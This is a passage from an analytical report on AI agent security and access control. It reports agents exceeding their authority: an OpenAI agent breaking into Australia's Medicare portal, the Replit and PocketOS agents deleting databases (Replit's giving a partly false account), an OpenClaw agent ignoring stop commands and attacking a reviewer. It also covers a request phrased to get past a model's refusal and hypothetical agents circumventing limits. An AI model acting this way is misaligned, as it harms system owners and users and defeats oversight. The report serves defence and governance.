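Aviv Nahum, who heads Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that a developer shouldn't make a system responsible for containing itself. That fits the Medicare case, where OpenAI's models were "supposed to" use published statistics but the environment let them do otherwise.

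OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and paged staff for an urgent review, though it made that judgement after studying the case. If the company is right, the same monitoring in June could have cut the time to discovery from weeks to minutes or hours. It might not have prevented the intrusion, because an agent can run a command before anyone answers a page. Pausing the agent automatically when an alert goes off would help more.

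Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced AI companies couldn't see its agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor what their agents do while the agents are running.

### Other disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. According to Smalley and Greig, its agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website over the summer. The number of cases is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how much of its records OpenAI has searched. The review of those records goes back to November 2025, and in September the company expected it to take months.

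Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and had added a fourth by 9 September, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

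Anthropic's models had received a task that involved hacking, but OpenAI's agent was answering a question about skin medicines. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will stay out of other people's systems just because its task is harmless. It is less certain how often a released product would do this, because OpenAI's model lacked the usual safeguards.

### The legal position and a duty to notify

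When Albanese announced the incident, he said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government hasn't published its legal reasoning. When a reporter asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

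That day the government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted them all, but withheld the review itself. Accepting them doesn't commit it to adopting every measure they mention. Under one recommendation, it need only "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Under another, officials need only consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which could apply when a company's AI model does harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Proving that offence wouldn't require showing that OpenAI meant its agent to break in.

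Ministers went further than the recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. It would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber security incidents "rapidly". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Kwon had already told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

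If a duty to notify had required a report within, say, three days of discovery, Services Australia could have started work on the flaw in mid-August rather than mid-September, though the duty wouldn't have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal. The report would also have to go to an office that reads its messages promptly, rather than to a public inbox checked once a day.

The reporting duty would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI discovered the access, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. It could also discourage a company from looking, if finding an incident exposes the company to prosecution. The review seems to have anticipated this, since it also recommended exploring legal protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. But OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it reviewed its old records after the Hugging Face break-in.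 A reporting law that didn't also require monitoring would depend on companies choosing to review theirs.

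## Which failures recur with AI agents and which are new

People call both the Context.ai token theft and the Medicare intrusion AI incidents. Hackers could have stolen Context.ai's tokens in the same way if its product had been a calendar app with no AI, but the Medicare intrusion happened because an agent chose its own way of answering a question. A company that already looks after its service accounts would therefore learn little from the token theft but a good deal from the intrusion.

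A failure is old if a fixed script could produce it, and new if it requires software that chooses its own steps. Because a programmer can write a script to do almost anything, including delete a company's database, this test should count only scripts that someone would have written in good faith for the same task, bugs included.

| Failure | Before AI agents | With AI products or agents | Could a fixed script produce it? |
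|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inventory | HUD's list of bots | Vercel employee's unapproved AI tool | Yes |
| No clear owner | GSA's security plans | Surveys only | Yes |
| Late removal | GSA's retired bots | Surveys only | Yes |
| Excess scope | Microsoft's test application | PocketOS's token, Amazon's misconfigured role | Yes |
| Lost attribution | HUD's database searches | EchoLeak | Yes |
| Tokens concentrated at suppliers | Heroku and Travis CI | Drift, Context.ai | Yes |
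| Fast errors | Knight Capital | PocketOS's deletion | Yes, by repeating one fault |
| Use of a spare permission | Cloudflare's Smartsheet account, after theft | PocketOS's token, with no thief | Only if someone steals the login or rewrites the script |
| Instructions arriving in data | Tymshare's compiler, SQL injection | EchoLeak | Only where a programmer left an opening |
| Routes the operator didn't foresee | None | Medicare portal | No |
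| Purpose that no script records | None | Replit, Medicare portal | No |

The table lists no incident in which an agent did harm because nobody owned it or because it stayed in place after it was no longer needed. The evidence that agents share those weaknesses comes from surveys.

### Failures that recur unchanged

Agents seem to be missing from company lists much as HUD's bots were. Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports answers from 418 IT and security professionals. In the past year, 82% had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so several times. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

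In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, which the alliance treats as a contradiction. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half had found an unknown agent and were still highly confident. But finding an unknown agent is also a reason to feel more confident, so the overlap is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it seems.

In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

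*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists agents alongside service accounts, keys and tokens, and says all of them are neglected because they have no process like the one for staff. A service account that someone sets up for a project and forgets becomes "a permanent unmonitored path to personal data", and the same would be true of a forgotten agent.

Excess access can let an agent skip an approval step. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. Amazon has cited only misconfigured access controls. Either way, the failure is old, because a script running under that engineer's login would have skipped the same approval.

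Attributing work that one program hands to another was also hard before agents, since ordinary programs call each other all the time. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that each hand-off should narrow what the next program may do. No standard in use can verify this across several hand-offs, and the paper calls that the central gap in accountability. Agents will probably make the gap matter more. They can start extra tasks and create helper agents that the operator doesn't always see, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies.

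The guidance also warns that an agent system attracts thieves because it gathers users' requests, company documents and API keys in one place. Drift's store of tokens attracted them for much the same reason.

### Old failures that agents alter

Fast damage isn't new, since Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes without any AI. Agents can also repeat one mistake over and over, as a faulty script does. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components and found that endless retries and similar deadlocks made up 6% of them. But an agent that meets an obstacle may also try something different each time, which makes it harder to predict what it will damage next or to list afterwards what it damaged.

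People may also misjudge how easily they can stop an agent. Wang and colleagues describe a director at Meta who watched an agent running on a program called OpenClaw delete her email. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Nobody would expect a runaway script to obey a typed message, but an agent normally responds to messages, so its user can easily assume that a typed command will reliably stop it.

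Spare permissions change more than speed does, because an agent may find a use for one whenever it gets stuck.

Dern (2025) gives a hypothetical example in *AI Agents*. A company lets an agent shut down idle cloud servers to save money, and by mistake also lets it change access rules. When the agent reaches a server it isn't allowed to touch, it creates a new service account with the missing permission, uses it and leaves it in place. A cost-saving script with the same permissions would have stopped with an error message. Dern was writing for Oasis Security, which sells identity tools, but the PocketOS agent's use of a stray token shows that the scenario is plausible.

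Companies could easily miss such failures in testing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 published records of incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations. In 92 of them something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. Many involved robots or vehicles, and only 38 involved a generative AI system that took the action itself. Of those 38, 34 did harm. The paper compares the records with InjecAgent, a widely used kind of security test with 1,054 cases, all of which involve an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could therefore pass every case and still delete a database while trying to be helpful.

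### Failures that need software that chooses

Instructions arriving in data are the hardest failure to classify as recurring or new. Similar failures occurred in Tymshare's compiler and in websites open to SQL injection, but those programs followed fixed rules and programmers could repair them. Language models have no complete repair, and that difference seems large enough to call the failure new.

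An attacker can misuse an agent with an ordinary-sounding request, without hiding a message. Wang and colleagues mention a financial company whose account reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone sent it a request that sounded like routine administration. A reconciliation script could not have acted on such a request. The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example in which an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

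Failures in which an agent takes an unforeseen route are easier to classify as new. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. A price-comparison script would have printed a list. In another case from the same collection, a volunteer rejected code from an OpenClaw agent because an AI had written it. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its task was to contribute code, and nobody writing a script for that task would have included an attack on a reviewer. The agent in the Medicare case likewise responded to a question about skin medicines by running commands on a government server.

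These cases also show why agents are harder to monitor than bots. GSA could plan alerts around a baseline because a bot's script did the same work every time. An agent that handles 200 invoices on Monday may legitimately open 20,000 on Tuesday because someone asked it to check the whole year for duplicates. An alert threshold of 1,000 would flag this work, but raising it to 50,000 would let a thief take everything in one evening without triggering an alert. The Australian guidance adds that an agent can act differently on requests that look identical.

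This problem depends on how broad the agent's task is. An agent that only sorts support tickets will behave fairly consistently, while a general office assistant may not. Some actions are suspicious whatever the request. Answering a question about published health statistics never requires running commands on the publisher's server, which may be why OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion.

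Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 types and found every type both where a person took part in each step and where the AI took the lead. This doesn't rule out new failures with agents, because they compared AI systems with more and less independence, not agents with scripts. Their types are also broad. The one for going beyond a request includes both the egg purchase and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photo.

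### Three views of how to treat agents

*Agents are one more kind of non-human identity.* Lombardo, an identity specialist at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Assembly Required* that an agent is a "workload", meaning a running program that needs an identifier, credentials and permissions like any other. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They combine existing standards rather than inventing a new protocol. A task force working group has adopted the draft, but it isn't yet a standard.

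The best argument for this view is practical. Lombardo had seen repeated proposals for new token formats and new rules for replacing credentials, although tested ones existed. A company that builds a separate system for agents has to secure two systems and still has to find the owners and remove the old access. The failures that recur unchanged all support his view.

The Medicare portal is the hardest case for this view. The agent presented no credential there, so even a perfect system of agent identities would have had nothing to check. The draft does cover monitoring, which might help the agent's operator. Lombardo also accepts that agents carry different risks. The first he lists is that an agent decides which tools to use while it is running.

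Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) argues that an agent acts for a particular person, so the records should name both, and that text can change what an agent does, whereas a service account does what its code specifies. The second point sets agents apart, but the first doesn't, because HUD's attended bots also acted for particular people and needed both names in the log.

In a demonstration by Okta, an agent investigated a server for a security analyst. The model reliably refused to open the file of the system's scrambled passwords. When asked to examine a program's memory, which can also contain secrets but sounds like routine investigation, it agreed after a few attempts. A rule in the operating system then blocked the action. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells the rule, but it illustrates well how a plausible request can get past a model's judgement.

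Okta also says that existing tools for controlling powerful accounts become more important with agents, and one of its employees co-wrote the draft that calls agents workloads. The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Itamar Apelblat, who runs Token Security, goes further, saying in the alliance's announcement that "legacy controls don't work" for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues more carefully that fixed access policies can't keep up with an agent whose need for permissions changes from step to step.

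The Drift case suggests that the old controls can still work for AI agents. Salesloft sold Drift as an AI agent, and a list of approved network addresses kept the thieves out of Okta's Salesforce data.

*Agents should be managed like employees.* Microsoft (2025) called this "the clearest path forward" when it launched Agent 365, a product for tracking agents. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Joseph Fuller (2026) recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, with people still responsible for oversight. Dern quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that companies will onboard agents "just like you onboard an employee".

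Managers have long experience of supervising people who use judgement, but none of supervising a script that does. Employees also have a supervisor, a job description and a leaving date, all of which GSA's and HUD's bots lacked. Dern objects that agents have no designated owner or offboarding process, but this is neglect that a company could correct by doing what Fuller suggests.

The Replit agent's deletion is harder to address. Jason Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to change anything, as one would tell an employee. An employee who ignored those instructions would risk her job, and her manager could question her about it. The agent had no job to lose, and its account of what happened was partly false.

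An experiment suggests that the comparison can also affect supervisors. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool for some managers, to a colleague called Alex for others, and to an AI team member called Alex-3 for the rest.

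Most differences across the whole sample were not statistically significant. But among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", those reviewing Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those reviewing the tool's work. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result, 18% fewer errors found when the AI was presented as an employee, but its summary doesn't mention the weak overall findings. An effect in one subgroup can easily be chance, so this is little more than a reason for caution about giving agents names. It already matters to a fair number of companies, since 23% of the managers said theirs listed agents on organisation charts.

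Whether we compare agents to employees or to workloads may matter little. Microsoft's Agent 365 offers a register of agents, a unique ID for each and access limited to what each one needs, all of which would suit a service account equally well. The workload view seems right about how agents should get and lose access, but Okta is right that code no longer limits what they do while they have it. The employee view is useful for its point that somebody has to supervise the agent, though that doesn't require calling it a colleague.

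### The comparison with human insiders

People already show every failure that the test classes as new. An accountant may follow an instruction in a fraudulent email, a salesperson may find a way round a rule, and no script records why either of them opened a file. The Australian guidance compares a hijacked agent to an insider threat, and Lombardo calls an agent with poorly controlled credentials "a privileged insider with no audit trail". If these comparisons are right, the failures are new only to software, and companies have always dealt with them in their staff.

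That is correct about the behaviour but leaves out the access that goes with it. Companies let scripts log in at any hour without a second factor, partly because the script determined what would happen next. They accept unpredictability from staff because staff have managers, work at human speed and can lose their jobs or go to prison. An agent can have an employee's freedom to choose and a script's account, in which case neither set of reasons applies. Amazon's rule about two people approving a change relied on the person with the engineer's access being the engineer.

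Attacks also spread more easily when companies use copies of the same agent. A fraudulent email fools some employees and not others, and an employee who suspects it may warn her colleagues. Microsoft's customers all used the same Copilot, so an email that worked at one company had a good chance of working at the next. But Microsoft could also fix the flaw for every customer at once, which no company can do with its staff.

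### Why nobody can give a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, so sorting failures into old and new doesn't require statistics. Statistics are needed to decide which failures to tackle first, but the available data are poor.

The auditors at GSA and HUD found people with access they no longer needed, but no break-in. Their findings show that a weakness existed but give little indication of how often it leads to harm. Accounts of breaches, by contrast, cover only cases where somebody had already got in, and the company concerned usually decided what to reveal. Microsoft has never disclosed who owned its test application, and Amazon and the Financial Times still disagree about what Kiro did. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on incident databases built from news reports, acknowledges that its material isn't a complete record of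 what organisations repair privately.

Kumar and colleagues show that a percentage from such a collection can mislead because it depends on which sources are included. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of their records, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without that website and to 40% without the ten largest sources, so the 24% doesn't measure how often agents do harm.

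The registry's figures on autonomy need the same care. Real harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on assistants, but this doesn't mean that autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely. Most of the records on assistants come from researchers reporting a flaw before anyone exploited it, while most of those on autonomous systems come from things going wrong in use. The registry also can't show which safeguards work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish how any safeguard performed. The registry's compilers, whose employer sells security products for agents, are open about all this and warn against using it to estimate failure rates.

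Wang and colleagues' collection is larger but incomplete. They drew 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public databases, then checked a sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the total. Their definition of agents is also broad enough to include voice assistants, companion chatbots and a Tesla on Autopilot, so many of the incidents have nothing to do with access to an organisation's systems.

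Companies' unpublished reports might help, because they include incidents the news would never have covered. About a third of the 150 incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* came from such reports. But the study leaves out runs that went well. It also classifies incidents by the part of the system that failed, such as retrieval or tool use, so its main categories don't show how many involved excess permissions.

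Surveys at least include organisations where nothing went wrong. In the one that Token Security paid for, 65% of organisations had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. Data exposure was the most commonly reported effect, at 61%. The 65% is a share of organisations, not a rate per agent, so a bank with 10,000 agents and one incident counts the same as a small firm whose only agent failed every week. The alliance adds that no respondent said there was no material business impact. Either respondents forgot or left out minor incidents, or the questions encouraged them to describe every incident as serious.

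Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how many agents are in use or, better, how many tasks they carry out. The available figures mostly count organisations. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a survey of 228 professionals in which 67% worked for organisations that used agents to automate tasks. Microsoft cites a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, which it sponsored and the research company IDC produced, but this doesn't measure how many are in use now. Adding up companies' own lists would be unlikely to give a better total, because only 47% of security chiefs in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* were confident that they could identify all the agents in their systems.

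OpenAI probably comes closest to having counts of both cases and runs, but dividing its 19 published cases by the billions of runs under review would give a tiny, unreliable rate. This is because the review may have missed some cases, and the runs were for training and testing, not for customers.

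## Which access controls carry over to AI agents

Suppose the company with the supplier invoices now lets an AI agent pay them. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and tells the bank to send the money. To save time, the team gives the agent the old invoice bot's service account, which can also add suppliers, change their bank details and pay any amount. The account's password is three years old and works from any computer.

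*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a similar invented case. A team with a tight deadline gives a purchasing agent an existing account with broad permissions. During a data "fix", the agent changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. All later payments to those suppliers would then go to whoever owns the new bank accounts.

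Controls that companies already use for staff and older programs would improve this setup a good deal, but some of them do little about what the agent chooses to do.

### A register with a named owner

The company first lists the agent in a register, recording its purpose, its credentials and the systems it uses, and naming the finance manager as the person responsible for it. This should keep the company from losing track of the agent, as HUD lost track of its bots. A security analyst who sees an unfamiliar account paying suppliers at three in the morning can look it up and phone the manager. If the register is linked to personnel records, the manager's departure will prompt someone to find a new owner for the agent.

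Registering an agent doesn't restrict what it can do. A registered agent can still pay a false invoice or change a supplier's bank details, though the company will find out sooner whom to ask about what happened.

The register also misses agents that nobody reports. *Back to the Future* (2026), an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that employees often run agents on their own computers under their own logins. This makes a central register hard to keep, because other systems identify only the employee.

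### Narrow scope

Next, the company replaces the bot's account with one that can read invoices and purchase orders and pay suppliers already on file. The new account can't add a supplier or change bank details. These limits would have prevented the worst part of Bradshaw's case, whether the agent made the change by mistake, because of a planted instruction, or in an attempt to help.

The agent can still pay an invoice twice, or send $40,000 instead of $4,000. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "create payments" covers every payment. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry more detail, such as permission to make one payment of up to $4,000 to one supplier. But something other than the agent has to supply those details. If the agent misreads an invoice as $40,000 and requests a token for that amount, the token's limit won't prevent the overpayment.

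Paying invoices is also an easy job to scope because the steps are well known. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they leave the question open. A company could split a broad job among several agents with narrow permissions, though it would then have more identities to manage.

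The new account's limits don't apply to other credentials the agent finds, so the company should cancel the old bot's account and remove stray secrets from the agent's computer. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token from an unrelated file to delete a database. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. If the container holds only the files the agent needs, the agent has fewer old tokens to find.

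### Short-lived credentials

The company also replaces the three-year-old password with credentials that expire quickly. The benefit is easiest to see across all of a company's programs. If it issues credentials at a steady rate and cancels none early, then:

live credentials = credentials issued per day × lifetime in days

The illustrative numbers below assume that a large company issues 2,000 credentials a day. The last column also assumes that a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime.

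| Lifetime | Live credentials | Average time left for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 180,000 | 45 days |
| 1 day | 2,000 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | about 83 | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | about 21 | 7.5 minutes |

Fifteen minutes is about 0.0104 of a day, which gives 20.8 live credentials. The formula slightly underestimates the number of live credentials when lifetimes are short, because a long task needs several in succession. If each of the 2,000 daily tasks ran for eight hours, it would need 32 fifteen-minute credentials, and the company would issue 64,000 a day. About 667 would be live at any moment, one for each task in progress. That is still far fewer than 180,000, and none would outlast its task by more than 15 minutes.

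Short-lived credentials therefore reduce the damage from theft, and orphaned ones expire without anyone having to remember them. But if the agent uses a permanent secret to get each new credential, a thief can steal that secret instead. The concept paper mentions SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities. With it, software can check which program is making the request before issuing a short-lived identity, so the program doesn't have to store a password. A thief who controls the agent's computer might still be able to request credentials from there.

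None of this helps when the agent makes a bad payment with a valid credential. The payment still stands after the credential expires. A 15-minute lifetime is also long enough for an agent to do serious damage, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry proposal, combines short-lived identities with a fresh check at each critical operation. Suppose the finance manager shuts the agent down at 10:03, when its token has 12 minutes left. A fresh check would stop a payment at 10:04, but a system that checked only the token's expiry time would allow it. The fresh check wouldn't show whether the supplier was owed the money.

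### Network limits

The accounting system can refuse the agent's credentials unless they come from the agent's own server, much as Okta's IP address limits stopped the thieves with a Drift token. The company can also block all outgoing connections from that server except those to the accounting system and the bank.

Limiting the agent's outgoing connections to an approved list would make it harder for the agent to send company data to an attacker or break into an outside website. But the list has to include the bank, because the agent's job is to make payments, so the agent could still send money to an attacker. It could also leak data this way, because a payment usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read. An agent following a planted instruction could put confidential text in that reference, so the payment program should write it, using only the invoice number.

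### Separate identities for the agent and its user

NIST reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. If a buyer named Maria did this, the accounting system would log the agent's payments under her name, as it would with an attended bot. The agent would also have all her access, including access it doesn't need.

With delegated access, Maria and the agent keep separate identities. She signs in and asks the agent to pay a deposit. The agent sends the company's login server its own credential and proof that she has signed in. The server checks both, then issues a token that identifies Maria as the person the work is for and the agent as the program doing it. The accounting system can allow a payment only if both are authorized to make it, and it records both names.

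This would fix both problems with HUD's attended bot, whose machine login hid which employee was searching and could have opened records that the employee wasn't allowed to see. It wouldn't stop the agent from using the access it shares with Maria to pay the wrong supplier.

Delegation becomes harder when more people or programs are involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) has separate sections on chains of delegation and on agents that act for several users. It is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in and sharing identity information.

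Suppose Maria can approve payments up to $5,000 and her director up to $100,000, and both give the agent instructions in the same chat. If the agent combined their authority, Maria could get a $50,000 payment made by asking for it. If it always used the lower limit, the director couldn't use it to make payments above $5,000. The accounting system needs a record of whose request led to each payment, which is hard to establish once the agent has mixed their instructions.

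When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent may also get more access than it needs. A helper agent asked to look up an exchange rate, for example, doesn't need permission to pay anyone. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry the original authorisation along the chain of agents and help reduce access at each hand-off.

Two names in a log still don't show that Maria wanted a particular payment. In comments to NIST, published by Kotz in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions called for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. To make that distinction, the company would need to keep Maria's request as well as the payment record. For overnight payments that nobody requested individually, the log should name the agent and the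 standing instruction it followed.

### Logs that someone reads

GSA assigned log reviews to people who couldn't open the logs. To avoid that mistake, the invoice company should choose a reviewer outside the purchasing team, give her access to the logs and check that she can open them. She needs to see the invoice, the purchase order, the text the model received, each command it sent and the bank's response.

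She shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, since the Replit agent misinformed its user about whether he could recover his data. The bank statement is better evidence because the bank produces it independently. If she checks it against the purchase orders every morning, she can find a duplicate payment the next day instead of at the end of the year.

Reviewing logs limits how long a mistake can continue, but the first bad payment has already gone out by the time anyone reviews it. A reviewer may also miss a bad payment that looks normal, such as one for goods that never arrived.

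### An automatic end date

Finally, the company sets the agent's access to end on 31 March unless the finance manager renews it. If everyone forgets about the agent, it loses access. GSA's program had no such step, so people kept their access to retired bots.

The end date has to apply to the credentials themselves. A date in the register won't cancel a refresh token at the bank or a second account the agent created. The company also needs to warn the manager beforehand, or suppliers may go unpaid in April.

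Until 31 March, the agent can do everything it could do before. The manager may also renew its access every year without thinking, which would make the expiry date a formality.

### Limits on payments themselves

The company needs controls on each payment as well as on the account that makes it. One reader slightly overstated the reason in a comment under the NIST article, writing that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". A detailed permission can also limit an amount or a recipient.

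A company could limit an agent to $5,000 per payment and $50,000 a day. The bank or the payment program has to enforce these limits, because an agent might exceed a limit that appears only in its instructions. The program should also add up the payments for each invoice. Otherwise, an agent that can't pay a $12,000 bill all at once might split it into three payments of $4,000 to complete the task.

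A daily limit caps the loss for each day, but losses can add up until somebody notices. With a limit of $50,000 a day, an agent could send $250,000 to the wrong places if nobody checked for five working days.

The company could also hold each payment for 48 hours before the bank sends it, as Railway now does with deletions. During that time, an employee can cancel the payment without asking the recipient to return the money. The delay causes little trouble when an invoice isn't due for a month, but it helps only if someone checks the queue. Changes to supplier records are easier to reverse because the system can keep the old bank details.

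An agent that lost its ability to make payments after reading untrusted text could never pay invoices, because every invoice comes from outside the company. The company can instead take the important facts from records that the supplier's message can't change. The payment program would get the amount from the purchase order, the bank details from the supplier file and confirmation of delivery from the warehouse. If any of these differed from the invoice, the program would hold the payment.

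A sentence hidden in the invoice could then stop or perhaps delay a payment, but it couldn't raise the amount or redirect the money. The program would still pay if an employee created a false purchase order and someone falsely recorded a delivery, a fraud that companies faced long before agents. Booth and colleagues propose a more general version, in which software tracks where an agent's prompts and data came from and uses this to decide what the agent may do.

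### Approval before an irreversible step

Some payments need a person's approval, such as the first payment to a new bank account. The approval screen should take the supplier, account and amount directly from the payment program. If the agent writes the description instead, a planted instruction could lead it to describe a suspicious transfer as routine. The approval should apply only to those exact payment details, so the agent can't change the amount afterwards.

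The approval request should come through a separate screen that the agent can't operate. NIST warns that agents can use a feature of the MCP standard to request more information from their users, including passwords. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information. If an employee gives the agent her banking code, it can in effect approve its own payments.

The company also has to decide how many payments to send for approval. If the agent makes 400 payments a day and the manager spends one minute on each, approving them takes six hours and 40 minutes. If software sends her only the ten riskiest, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish in one hour and 40 minutes. In ten minutes, she might call a supplier about a changed bank account, which she couldn't do in one.

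### Whether people still check after many approvals

NIST argues that when an agent asks for permission too often, people get used to clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks in which hackers send one login prompt after another until the victim approves one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no measurements of people approving agents' requests.

Hospitals have had a similar problem with prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was not necessarily careless. But people who repeatedly dismiss warnings, and are right to, have less reason to read later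 ones carefully.

The experiment with human resources and finance managers is closer to the invoice example, because the managers were checking work they thought might have come from an AI. But each manager reviewed no more than five documents, so the experiment can't show what happens after hundreds of approvals.

The share of requests that people approve can't settle the question either. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a careful manager and a careless one will both approve nearly everything. The company could tell them apart by adding a few false requests, which the payment program would never carry out, and counting how many the manager rejects. This would also show whether she misses more of them towards the end of a long list.

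NIST mentions an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions as one way to reduce the number of requests. For example, the manager could approve a list of 40 payments in the morning, and the payment program would refuse anything not on the list. An invoice the agent reads later couldn't add a payment. This works well for routine bills but less well for open-ended jobs, where not all the steps are known at the start. The manager may also skim the list as quickly as she would click through 40 separate requests.

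### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper, published in February 2026, proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show how existing identity standards can be applied to agents. The project would cover much of what the invoice company needs, including ways to identify agents, limit and delegate their access, and link logged actions to the agents that took them. It is meant to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products in NIST's laboratory. The paper is mainly a request for advice and doesn't require companies to do anything.

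The project's scope leaves out two of the failures seen in recent incidents. It won't initially deal with outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in its answers, which is much like how the Copilot feature in the EchoLeak attack worked. However, the paper includes questions about how to prevent prompt injection and limit its effects.

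*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and calls the demonstration project "planned". NCCoE's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as a potential one. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which the page uses instead of "AI".) According to the page, the center has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback continuously.

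In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), which apply to agents' tokens as much as to any others. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how to issue, verify and cancel tokens. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with *Back to the Future*. NIST also has a separate project to adapt its standard security controls to AI, and its proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents.

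US agencies don't yet have a common identity system on which to base these controls. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Neither the concept paper nor *Back to the Future* reports a test of whether these controls reduce harm. The laboratory project would show that the products can work together, which is useful to a company installing them, but it wouldn't measure how many bad payments they prevent.

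### Proposals from the OpenID Foundation, OWASP and researchers

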